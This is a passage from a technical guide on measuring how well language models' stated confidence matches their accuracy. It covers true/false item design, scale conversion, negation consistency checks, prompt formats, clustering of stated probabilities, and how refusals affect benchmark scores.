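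Questions that combine old facts in new ways reduce the risk that a model saw the answer in training. The puck question requires the size of a puck and the size of a golf hole, and few texts compare the two. Wang and colleagues filled in templates, such as a request to name someone who won a given award between two given years. Changing the years produces questions that probably appear nowhere else. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, generated their events from stock returns. Questions about events after the end of training also avoid the problem, but they test forecasting rather than knowledge.

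It helps to report suspect items separately. In Li and colleagues' study, 19 of the 60 medical items also belonged to a public test suite on which TypeSafe may have evaluated or tuned Jev. Jev's lead over the comparison model was about the same on those 19 items as on the other 41, although a comparison on so few items could have detected only a large effect.

### Tricky items and random items

Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that much of the overconfidence reported in the literature came from the questions. Peter Juslin made a similar argument in 1994, blaming the informal way experimenters picked questions from almanacs.

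Gigerenzer and colleagues begin their argument with how people answer a question such as whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. A person first tries to remember the populations. Someone who remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 answers "Bonn" with 100% confidence. Someone who can't remember thinks about German cities in general and looks for a cue that goes with size, such as having a team in the Bundesliga, the top German football league. Neither city had one, so the person tries other cues until one separates the two cities. That cue determines both the answer and the confidence. If no cue works, the person guesses and says 50%.

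Gigerenzer and colleagues looked at pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in 1988/89. When only one city in a pair had a Bundesliga football team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. A person who has learned this from experience should pick the city with the team and state 91% confidence.

Suppose a quiz contains 100 such pairs. If the quiz writer drew them at random, the respondent gets about 91 right and is calibrated. But a writer who wants interesting questions will favor the surprising pairs, where the city without a team is larger. If 40 of the 100 pairs are like that, the respondent gets 60 right at 91% confidence and looks 31 points overconfident.

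Gigerenzer and colleagues report two experiments that confirmed their predictions about when overconfidence appears, disappears or reverses. They also predicted that people's estimates of how many of the last 50 questions they got right would differ from their confidence in the individual answers, because people would base the estimates on their record on similar tests and the confidence on facts about cities. Anyone running a quiz can ask for this estimate at the end and compare it with the sum of the stated probabilities.

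People are also overconfident on questions that aren't obscure trivia. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments in which Lee Ross and his colleagues had people predict their own and other people's behaviour, and found roughly 10 to 15% overconfidence over more than 10,000 judgments. But predictions chosen by a researcher aren't necessarily a random sample. Griffin and Tversky (1992) addressed this objection more directly and showed that item selection was not enough to eliminate overconfidence.

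Hand-picked questions also tend to be harder than random ones, so any difference in results between the two sets may partly reflect difficulty. An early attempt to separate the effects of selection and difficulty using questions about cities failed because German participants did practically as well on pairs of US cities as on pairs of German ones, although they didn't recognise many of the American names.

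Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) proposed random error as a different explanation. Suppose a respondent is guessing on every item but carelessly writes 50% half the time and 60% the other half. Mean confidence is 55% and accuracy is 50%. The scale goes no lower than 50%, so errors can only raise stated confidence, and the respondent looks overconfident on any set of such items, whether or not they were chosen at random.

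Selection can therefore create overconfidence, but it doesn't account for all of it. Someone estimating a respondent's overconfidence in some area should draw items at random from a list that covers it. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, trace this advice to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who also allowed constructing items that keep the properties of the real environment. A firm testing a model for its help desk can draw from its customers' past questions. General knowledge has no such list, and every substitute is biased in some way. Wang and colleagues kept only subjects whose Wikipedia pages get a lot of traffic, so their results are about well-known things. Tricky items are still useful for finding popular misconceptions that a model has picked up, as long as they are scored separately.

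### Turning an existing test into true/false items

Large multiple-choice tests already contain good questions with checked answers, and converting them is easier than writing new ones. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, made two items from each question, one with the correct answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong option. Each item showed the question and the proposed answer, and the model had to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". A test of 100 questions therefore becomes 200 items, exactly half of which are true.

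The model's confidence was measured as the probability it gave to the token "True", known as P(True). The biggest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a large and varied collection of tests, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

After the conversion, a respondent who guesses gets 50% right instead of 25%. The two items from one question are not independent, so a bootstrap should resample questions, not items. The two items also have to go into separate model runs or to different people, because a respondent who sees both can tell that at most one is true.

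The choice of wrong option also matters. Kadavath and colleagues illustrate their format with a question about the first US president that includes Michael Jackson as a wrong option. An item made from that option tests very little, but always using the most tempting wrong answer would bring back the problem of tricky items. Picking a wrong option at random is the better default, and it leaves the difficulty to whoever wrote the original test.

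The model being tested shouldn't write the wrong options. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write three wrong options for each question, then tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini itself. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible, so a model may be especially likely to choose wrong options it wrote.

Some multiple-choice questions can't be converted to a format without options. If a question asks which of four animals is the fastest, removing the other three makes the right answer wrong if an unlisted animal is faster.

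### Half-range and full-range scales

The puck item uses a half-range scale: true or false first, then 50–100% for that choice. On a full-range scale, the respondent gives 0–100% that the statement is true, and there is no separate choice. To convert a full-range answer *p*:

- if *p* is above 50%, the answer is "true" and the confidence is *p*;
- if *p* is below 50%, the answer is "false" and the confidence is 1 − *p*.

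A 20% probability that a statement is true is the same as answering "false" with 80% confidence. A probability of exactly 50% favors neither answer, so scorers usually count it as half right.

Converting a full-range answer to a half-range one doesn't change its Brier score. A 20% probability that a statement is true becomes an answer of "false" with 80% confidence. If the statement is false, the full-range penalty is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 and the half-range penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. But the conversion can change measured calibration, because it can hide a tendency to overestimate how likely statements are to be true. Suppose a respondent gives 80% to fifty statements, of which 35 are true, and 20% to another fifty, of which 5 are true. On the full-range scale both probabilities are 10 points too high, so the ECE is 0.10. After conversion, all hundred answers have 80% confidence and 80 are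 correct (35 from the first fifty and 45 from the second), so the ECE is zero.

The scale also changes what AUROC measures. With full-range answers, it measures knowledge of the subject, or how well the respondent separates true statements from false ones. After conversion, it measures discrimination, as in the fifty-answer example. A published AUROC from a true/false quiz is hard to interpret unless the report gives the scale.

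The arithmetic conversion between the two scales is exact, but people don't necessarily give equivalent numbers on them. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, David Ronis and Frank Yates (1987) found that overconfidence depends partly on how the experimenter asks for confidence and partly on the kind of judgment, with general-knowledge questions producing some of the greatest overconfidence. The format may matter because the half-range scale makes people commit to an answer before they rate it. Comparisons between people and models should therefore use the same scale for both.

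Some quizzes mix the formats by asking respondents to choose true or false and then give a 0–100% probability that their choice is right. With only two options, a probability below 50% contradicts the choice. The respondent may have changed their mind, or may have misread the scale and given the probability that the statement is true. These answers should be counted separately, because silently converting them would treat misunderstandings as valid answers.

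### Asking about a statement and its negation

Full-range answers allow a consistency check that needs no answer key. You ask for the probability that a statement is true and, in a separate run, for the probability that its negation is true. The two should sum to one. The runs have to be separate because a model that can see its first answer can subtract it from one to get the second.

Li and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim having support and 0.6 to it lacking support. Someone who treats these numbers as fair prices for bets that pay £1 would pay 70p to bet that the claim has support and 60p to bet that it doesn't. Exactly one bet pays out, so they spend £1.30 to get £1 back and lose 30p whatever the truth is. If the numbers summed to less than one, an opponent could guarantee a profit by buying both bets from them. A set of bets with a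 guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and a theorem by de Finetti connects such bets with probabilities that contradict each other.

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit, which lets them include many related events at once, not only pairs. They found substantial incoherence in models' forecasts, and more when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the incoherence ten times worse.

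An earlier experiment, *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025), used claims that nobody has settled, such as a claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. GPT-4o wrote the claims and their negations, and Freedman and Toni checked them by hand. They asked seven models for the probability of each statement, from 0% to 100%, and averaged five answers, so chance variation between runs explains little of the result. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. On average across the models, the sum was off by more than 5 points for 86% of pairs, by more than 10 for 72% and by more than 15 for 64%. GPT-4o-mini was off by more than 15 points on 45% of pairs, and Llama 3 8B on 91%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made no difference to the averages. All seven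 models date from 2024 or earlier.

Li and colleagues ran a more careful test in September 2026. They used 60 medical research questions and 100 pairs of sentences, where the label describes whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the three possible labels on each item, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions. They compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and got two sets of probabilities from Qwen, one from the tokens for "yes" and "no" and the other by having it write its probabilities out.

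| | Average miss | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written out | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |

Jev has the smaller average miss. TypeSafe built Jev and sells access to it, while Li and colleagues are at Northeastern University in Shenyang, China. They compared Jev with only one model, an open one with its reasoning mode switched off, so the result doesn't show that Jev is more coherent than language models in general. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied this check almost perfectly.

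They also tried to rule out the obvious explanations. Jev's answers vary slightly when the same question is repeated, but this would produce a miss of only 0.013. A more confident system has less room to miss because its numbers lie near 0 and 1, but the gap was just as large on pairs where both systems gave similar probabilities. Double negatives such as "not a contradiction" might have confused Qwen, but without those labels its token probabilities missed by even more, 0.385. For the label "entailment", which means that the second sentence follows from the first, Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the statement that the label applied and only 0.42 for the statement that it did not.

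The table also shows that Qwen's two sets of numbers err in opposite directions. Qwen rejects both statements too often when measured by its tokens, and accepts both too often when measured by its written probabilities. At least part of the incoherence must therefore come from the method used to get the numbers out of the model. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) found similar evidence in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained classifiers to read probabilities from the internal activations of twelve models, and the results were close to coherent, though they tested statements of the form "given *x*, *P*" and not negations.

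A miss could also come from the change of wording alone. In Li and colleagues' study, "not X" and "either Y or Z" meant the same thing, yet Jev's probabilities for the two differed by 0.06 on average, about as much as its miss on negations. Imel and Qi (2026) controlled for this in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, using simulations in which small open models play people who revise their opinions after seeing what others think. Their main test used 24 made-up situations with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and compared the miss between the two outcomes with the change caused by a paraphrase. In all three models, the miss was two to ten times larger than that change. Both statements were positive, so the miss didn't depend on the word "not".

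On 48 real fact-checking claims, the one model tested gave probabilities that summed to 1.19 on average. The average sum was 1.35 for claims that fact-checkers had supported and 1.02 for those they had refuted. Each request also included the agent's earlier opinion and those of four others, so a plain quiz item could well give a different sum.

Imel and Qi's remedy is to average the first answer with one minus the second. If a model gives 0.8 to "the token is red" and 0.4 to "the token is blue", the repaired probability of red is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. If the token is red, the original penalties are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10, and the repaired penalty is 0.09. The repaired penalty is never higher than the average of the original two, but it can be higher than one of them, as it is here for the first wording. The repair also requires two runs per item.

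A model can pass the negation check without knowing anything by answering 50% to every question. The check only finds contradictions, so testing whether the probabilities are right requires an answer key.

### Multiple choice and open answers

The answer format can change measured overconfidence even when the respondent's knowledge and stated confidence stay the same. Suppose a respondent knows 35% of the answers, guesses the rest and always states 80% confidence. With open questions, where a guess is hardly ever right, accuracy is 35% and overconfidence is 45 points. With four options, a quarter of the guesses succeed, so accuracy rises to 51% and overconfidence falls to 29 points. With true/false items, overconfidence is 12.5 points.

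Chhikara's experiment shows how much of this happens with real models. Chhikara gave models 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA, first as open questions and then with the right answer and three wrong ones to choose from. The "guessing alone" column below shows the accuracy each model would have reached with the options if it had again got right the questions it answered correctly in open form and guessed at random on the rest.

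| Model | Accuracy, open | Guessing alone | Accuracy, with options | ECE, open | ECE, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 51% | 73% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 40% | 65% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 31% | 47% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 29% | 46% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 29% | 45% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 29% | 44% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

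Guessing explains 16 of GPT-4o's 38 extra points. The other 22 presumably come from recognising answers it couldn't recall or ruling out weak options.

ECE fell mainly because the models' accuracy rose. Their confidence hardly changed, so the drop doesn't show a great improvement in how well they judge themselves. If a respondent is overconfident at every level, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, GPT-4-turbo's mean confidence was about 82% in both formats, and GPT-4o-mini's went from about 83% to 79%.

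Chhikara concludes that wrong options distract larger models more easily, because 8% of the changes that the options caused in GPT-4o's results turned a right answer wrong, compared with 6% for GPT-4o-mini. But the smaller model did worse when the harm is measured against the questions each model had answered correctly without options. With options, GPT-4o-mini got 109 of about 366 such questions wrong (30%), and GPT-4o got 137 of about 1,520 wrong (9%).

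In an older experiment, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". The number of options, and so the guessing rate, stayed the same, but accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model avoided the new option, and showing it twenty worked examples didn't help. To choose "none of the above", a model has to judge that every other option is wrong, not just pick the one that looks best. True/false items also require judging one answer at a time, yet the same models handled those well, so the phrase itself may have been part of the problem. These were base models from 2022, and the result may not hold for current ones.

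Recent systems still give different probabilities when they compare options than when they judge each one alone. When Li and colleagues asked which of the three labels applied, and separately whether each one did, Jev's probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average and Qwen's token probabilities by 0.13. The probabilities from the three separate questions summed to 1.14 for Jev and 0.71 for Qwen. Rescaling them to sum to one didn't bring Jev's closer to its multiple-choice answers, but it reduced Qwen's average difference to 0.085. A rule such as "send anything below 90% to a person" therefore needs a new threshold when the format changes.

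Calibration also depends on what the confidence question refers to. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked five models either how confident they were in their answer or how uncertain they were about the question as a whole. Confidence in the answer was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and uncertainty about the question on open ones. This was true of averages over several tests, but not of every model on every test. On a set of yes/no questions, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.103 for confidence and 0.079 for uncertainty.

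### Questions with several right answers

Open questions often have more than one right answer, which distorts any confidence measure based on sampling agreement, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. Wang and colleagues compare two questions about painkillers. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model correctly answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 runs. Asked to name an over-the-counter headache drug, it is again right in 18 of 20 runs, but it names acetaminophen in 6 and ibuprofen in 12. Sampling agreement therefore gives acetaminophen a confidence of 90% on the first question and 30% on the second, although the model is equally reliable on both.

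Their 12,000 questions have one, two, four or six right answers each. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

When a question has several right answers, accuracy rises because more answers count as right, much as it rises with a higher guessing rate. Sampling agreement falls because the model spreads its runs over several good answers. Using agreement as the measure of confidence is therefore 3 points overconfident on questions with one right answer and 26 points underconfident on questions with six. A model that knows more right answers can spread its runs over more of them, and agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter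 model but by only 6 for the 8-billion one.

P(True) and stated confidence are more stable because they don't depend on how often the model repeats itself. This stability is of little value for stated confidence, which stays above 92% while the model gets about half the answers wrong. Wang and colleagues address the problem by adding up the probabilities of the different answers the model produces, so that two good answers count together instead of against each other.

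True/false items avoid the problem of questions with several correct answers. "Ibuprofen is a drug that people take for headaches" is true no matter how many other drugs people take for them.

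## Asking a model to state a number

The simplest way to find out how sure a model is about an item is to ask it. A complete prompt for a true/false item could read:

> Decide whether the statement below is true or false. If you are unsure, choose the answer that you think is more likely.
>
> Statement: An ice hockey puck fits in a golf hole.
>
> Also give the probability that your answer is right, as a whole number from 50 to 100, where 50 means that you are guessing and 100 means that you are certain.
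>
> Reply with two lines and nothing else. Write "Answer:" and then true or false on the first line, and "Probability:" and then the number on the second.

The explanation of 50 and 100 matters because a model could otherwise read the number as a general rating of confidence. Dai and Wang labelled the ends of their 0–100 scale "no confidence at all" and "absolute certainty". A model guessing between true and false could reasonably write 0 on that scale, which a scorer would treat as near-certainty that the answer is wrong. The *ConfidenceBench* prompt avoids this by explaining what three numbers mean, including 25 for a random guess among four options.

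Asking for a whole number and a fixed layout makes the replies easy for a program to read. In a pilot where Dai and Wang didn't ask for a whole number, about 8% of replies contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90". The prompt above has no sample reply because a sample would include a number, and the model may then give answers closer to that number.

The prompt also doesn't include a scoring rule, and neither do the prompts in *ConfidenceBench* and Dai and Wang. You could add a sentence about the Brier score. People may need to be told that stating their true confidence gives them the best expected score, since they might otherwise guess at what the tester wants. The extra sentence could also change the confidence a model states. If people and models take the same quiz, they should get the same instructions.

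### Before or after the answer

The prompt above gets the answer and the number in one reply, which takes a single run and makes clear which answer the number refers to. Researchers can instead collect the answer first, then show it to the model in a separate run and ask for its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did this, with ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" in place of numbers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a similar scale and converted each phrase to the middle of its range, from 5% to 95%. With this conversion, a model that is always right and always "almost certain" is scored as 5 points underconfident.

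*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes between a number given before the model works on a question and one given afterwards. The early number is the probability of getting the question right given only the question, while the late number also takes account of the reasoning and the answer. If a model gets a question right in six runs out of ten, the ideal early number is 60% in every run. A late number can be higher in the successful runs and lower in the others, so it is more likely to separate right answers from wrong ones.

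Many current models reason at length before they reply, so even a probability on the first line of the reply comes after the reasoning. To get a number from before the reasoning, the tester has to ask for the number alone. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for the model's confidence that it can solve a maths problem, with an instruction not to solve it.

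Some evidence suggests that when a model states its confidence after answering, it bases the number on the finished answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered a model's internal activity at different points in the text. The changes substantially affected the stated confidence when made just after the answer, but had no detectable effect when made just before it.

Some testers ask the model to criticize its answer before it states a number. The prompt in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tells the model to name its shakiest step, consider whether a different answer is defensible, and lower its confidence if the reasoning has a weak link. An instruction like this lowers the stated numbers, which improves the ECE of an overconfident model but would make a calibrated one underconfident. AUROC is the better test of whether the self-criticism helps, since it ignores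 the overall level of confidence.

### Early experiments with prompts and repeated runs

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad comparison of such methods, covering five models and eight sets of questions. When asked simply for an answer and a confidence, the models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. The average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's stated confidence was of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

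They compared the plain prompt with four others:

- Chain of thought: the model reasons step by step before it gives the answer and the number.
- Self-probing: a new session shows the model the question with a "possible answer" and asks how likely that answer is to be correct.
- Multi-step: the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the tester multiplies them. Five steps at 95% each give 77%.
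- Top-K: the model gives its *K* best guesses with a probability for each, a method from Tian and colleagues (2023). On a true/false item with *K* = 2, the model has to put a number on the answer it rejects.

No prompt was best everywhere. Self-probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4, and Top-K did best on GPT-3.5. Some gains in calibration came only from higher accuracy. For example, GPT-4 with chain of thought got 93.6% of a set of school maths problems right and stated 100% confidence on every one. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, but its stated confidence couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong.

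Repeated runs helped more with discrimination. Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each question five times, using chain of thought, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. The average AUROC rose from 0.56 for a single stated number to 0.73. On the maths problems it rose from 0.55 to 0.93, probably because calculations can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers rarely agree. Calibration also improved, to an average ECE of 0.187, but a single run with the Top-K prompt did slightly better, at 0.178.

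They also tried combining agreement with the stated numbers. Their "Avg-Conf" method adds up the confidences from the runs that gave the chosen answer and divides by the sum of all the confidences. If a model answers "true" at 80%, "true" at 70% and "false" at 60% in three runs, agreement alone gives "true" a confidence of 2/3, or 67%, and Avg-Conf gives 150/210, or 71%.

Xiong and colleagues recommend running the Top-K prompt several times and combining the results with either Avg-Conf or a method based on the order of the guesses. On GPT-4, Avg-Conf had a higher AUROC than agreement alone on five of six question sets. But its AUROC on the maths problems was 0.41, worse than chance, and the two methods had the same average across the six sets.

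Avg-Conf did less well in a later paper, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025). With three runs, its ECE was worse than that of one plain request on Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. This may be because Avg-Conf is 100% whenever all three runs give the same answer, whatever numbers the model stated, so a model that repeats its mistakes looks certain of them. Xu and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, and if they did so for these runs, there was little variation between them to measure.

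For true/false items, a simpler method is to convert each reply to the probability that the statement is true and take the mean. The three runs above convert to 80%, 70% and 40%, so the average is 63%. If all three replies had been "true", at 80%, 70% and 60%, the average would be 70%, while agreement and Avg-Conf would both be 100%.

Averaging the probabilities from several runs never gives a worse Brier score than the average of the runs' individual scores, for the same reason that averaging a statement with its negation helps. But a user who asks once gets a single reply, so *ConfidenceBench* scores each of its three runs separately and then averages the scores.

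Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time on the benchmark's 200 questions, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. The standard error from having only 200 questions is larger, about 3 points, and more runs would not reduce it because they don't add questions.

### The model's own answer

Self-probing may have worked partly because the model no longer treated the answer as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026) tests this by placing the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn of a chat.

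Six open models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". The difference was 16 points for P(True), so the effect isn't limited to what the model writes out. The models varied widely, with a difference in stated percentages of 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. The difference was 11 points for GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study.

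This result may be surprising, because models often defer to users. The study's explanation is that a model treats an answer it appears to have produced as likely to be correct, since it would otherwise have produced a different one.

Two features of the multiple-choice experiment weaken that explanation. The experimenters put all four options into the model's turn, one at a time, including options the model would never have chosen. They also changed the wording, asking about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so the turn may not account for the whole difference. But the effect persisted on open questions, which have no options to insert. The stated percentages differed by an average of 10 points for maths problems and 16 for knowledge questions.

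The suggested remedy is to paste the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for the number. This reduced the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average, but the percentages were still incoherent. The confidences in a question's four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their sum averaged between 135% and 243% with the answer in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% with it in the model's.

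The remedy suits a firm that wants the best available estimate of whether an answer is right. But if the quiz is meant to measure how much users can trust the percentages they see in ordinary chats, the answer should stay in the model's turn.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

Xu and colleagues separated estimating confidence from answering. In their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly. It then answers them in response to a separate prompt. If it estimates seven and gets five right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on that group.

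The questions were multiple-choice and covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The table gives the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level. These averages are recalculated from the individual results because the published averages for Claude and GPT-4o seem to have been swapped.

| Model | Answer and confidence for each question | Answer ten, then estimate the number right | Estimate without answering |
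|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, since both use a count out of ten and differ mainly in whether the model answers the questions in the same prompt. Leaving out the answers helped all three models. GPT-4o's error was 43% lower than with the usual method in the first column, a smaller drop than the 58% that Xu and colleagues report.

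They argue that producing an answer dominates the process, and the model defaults to a standard high number. But much of the gain may come from lowering stated confidence in general. On college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% right, the ECE rose to 0.171 for both, from 0.014 for Llama and 0.042 for Claude. A model that is 90% accurate can't be overconfident by more than 10 points overall, so these errors must be mostly underconfidence. The method did best on the expert questions, where the usual confidence numbers were far too high.

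It also gives one number for ten questions, so the tester can't tell from it which answers to check. In a true/false quiz it is most useful as an extra question at the start, whose answer the tester can compare with the sum of the probabilities the model states later.

Xu and colleagues also had the models answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models' stated confidence changed with the role, while their accuracy stayed about the same. A quiz prompt should therefore leave out openings such as "You are an expert in geography". Dai and Wang found that asking GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster barely changed its ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′, but that ratio doesn't measure the overall level of confidence, which the roles changed in Xu and colleagues' study.

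### The scale and the favourite numbers

Newer models still mostly give a few round numbers. Dai and Wang tested six main models on 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 1,319 school maths problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions. On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of its replies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68%. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

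Unusual scales weakened the preference for multiples of five but did not remove it. GPT-5.2 gave multiples of five 77% of the time on a scale from 0 to 73, compared with 94% on the usual scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, about 9% of its numbers were well outside the permitted range.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave every model its best ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ and its lowest ECE. GPT-5.2's ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the lowest meta-*d*′ for every model.

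This recommendation still needs testing, partly because much of the improvement in ECE depends on how answers are grouped. On the knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 when the groups covered equal ranges of confidence, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when they contained equal numbers of answers.

Some of the published figures are also hard to believe. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the maths problems right, although Xiong and colleagues reported 93.6% for GPT-4 on problems from the same collection three years earlier. If marking errors explain the low score, they also explain some of the apparent overconfidence. Gemini's results are inconsistent too. If it stated a confidence of 100 in 68% of replies, and was right in 79% of those and 78% overall, then about 65% of its wrong answers had the highest possible confidence. Its AUROC then couldn't be much above 0.6, but Dai and Wang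 report 0.79.

The clustering doesn't depend on the marking. When Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to maths questions from three open reasoning models for *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%. The clustering persisted after training meant to improve calibration. But in *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range and was right more often when it stated higher confidence.

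When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models kept to the same high numbers instead of spreading out, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. But Dai and Wang told the models that 60 meant no confidence at all, which conflicts with its ordinary meaning as a probability. The 50–100 scale in the prompt at the start of this section may not cause the same trouble, because a guess on a true/false item really does have a 50% chance of being right. A tester who wants to be safe can try both the full and half-range scales on a few dozen items.

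Clustering makes a calibration curve much less informative than it looks. If GPT-5.2 followed the pattern above on a 100-item quiz, it would give about 42 answers at 95% confidence, 43 at two other values, and 15 scattered over the rest of the scale. At 95%, the standard error of the share correct would be about 3 percentage points. Many of the points for the 15 scattered answers would represent a single answer, so they would lie at either 0% or 100%. A line through all the points would mostly show noise, so the plot should show how many answers each point represents.

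The ECE then depends almost entirely on the number the model states most often. Gemini states 100% in 68% of its replies, and 79% of those are correct. That 21-point gap accounts for 0.14 of its ECE of 0.15. Relabelling 100% as 79% would remove most of that error without improving discrimination.

### Replies without a usable number

Some replies can't be scored directly because the model refuses, writes "it depends", gives a range, or runs out of space before it reaches the number. Dai and Wang excluded replies that didn't follow the format. Excluding them is harmless if they occur at random, but models may refuse more often on hard questions.

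Suppose one model answers 80 easy items at 90% confidence, gets 72 right and refuses the 20 hardest. If the tester drops the refusals, the model's Brier score is 0.09. A second model has the same confidence and accuracy on the easy items, but it also answers the hard ones at 50% confidence and gets ten right. Its Brier score is 0.122. Lower scores are better, so the model that refused ranks higher, although both have the same knowledge and the second answered every item with confidence that matched its accuracy.

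*ConfidenceBench* deals with this by treating a refusal as a random choice among the four options at 25% confidence. The equivalent for a true/false item is to count a refusal as half a right answer at 50% confidence, which would give both models in the example 0.122. But this rule can be too lenient. A model that refused every question would get an expected Brier score of 0.1875, better than five of the fifteen models in the benchmark.

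It also counts every refusal as an admission of ignorance. Most refusals in *ConfidenceBench* came from questions such as what the fifth word of a Harry Potter chapter is, and most of those refusals were about copyright. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, in 18.7% of its replies. The results table counts only its 488 usable replies out of 600, so readers can't be sure the published scores follow the 25% rule.

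The tester should settle these rules before the first run. The tester could reasonably repeat the request once with a reminder of the format, use the midpoint if the model gives a range, and score any number still missing as 50%. The report should give the number of missing replies for each model and the scores with and without them.

### Large tests and recent figures

Few large tests ask for a number with each answer. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, supplied the items for Chhikara's experiment, in which GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.45 without answer options. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, some multiple-choice and some with short answers. Scale AI, which publishes the results, ranks models by accuracy but also calculates a calibration error from their stated confidence. It uses the root mean square (RMS) of the gaps:

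RMS calibration error = √( Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² )

This gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does and is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups. For the fifty-answer example, it is √0.012, or 0.11, compared with an ECE of 0.08.

Scale AI's figures from February 2026, as the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces them, are very different from those in *ConfidenceBench* for the same models:

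| Model | *ConfidenceBench*: accuracy | ECE | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 45.9% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 34.4% | 0.46 |

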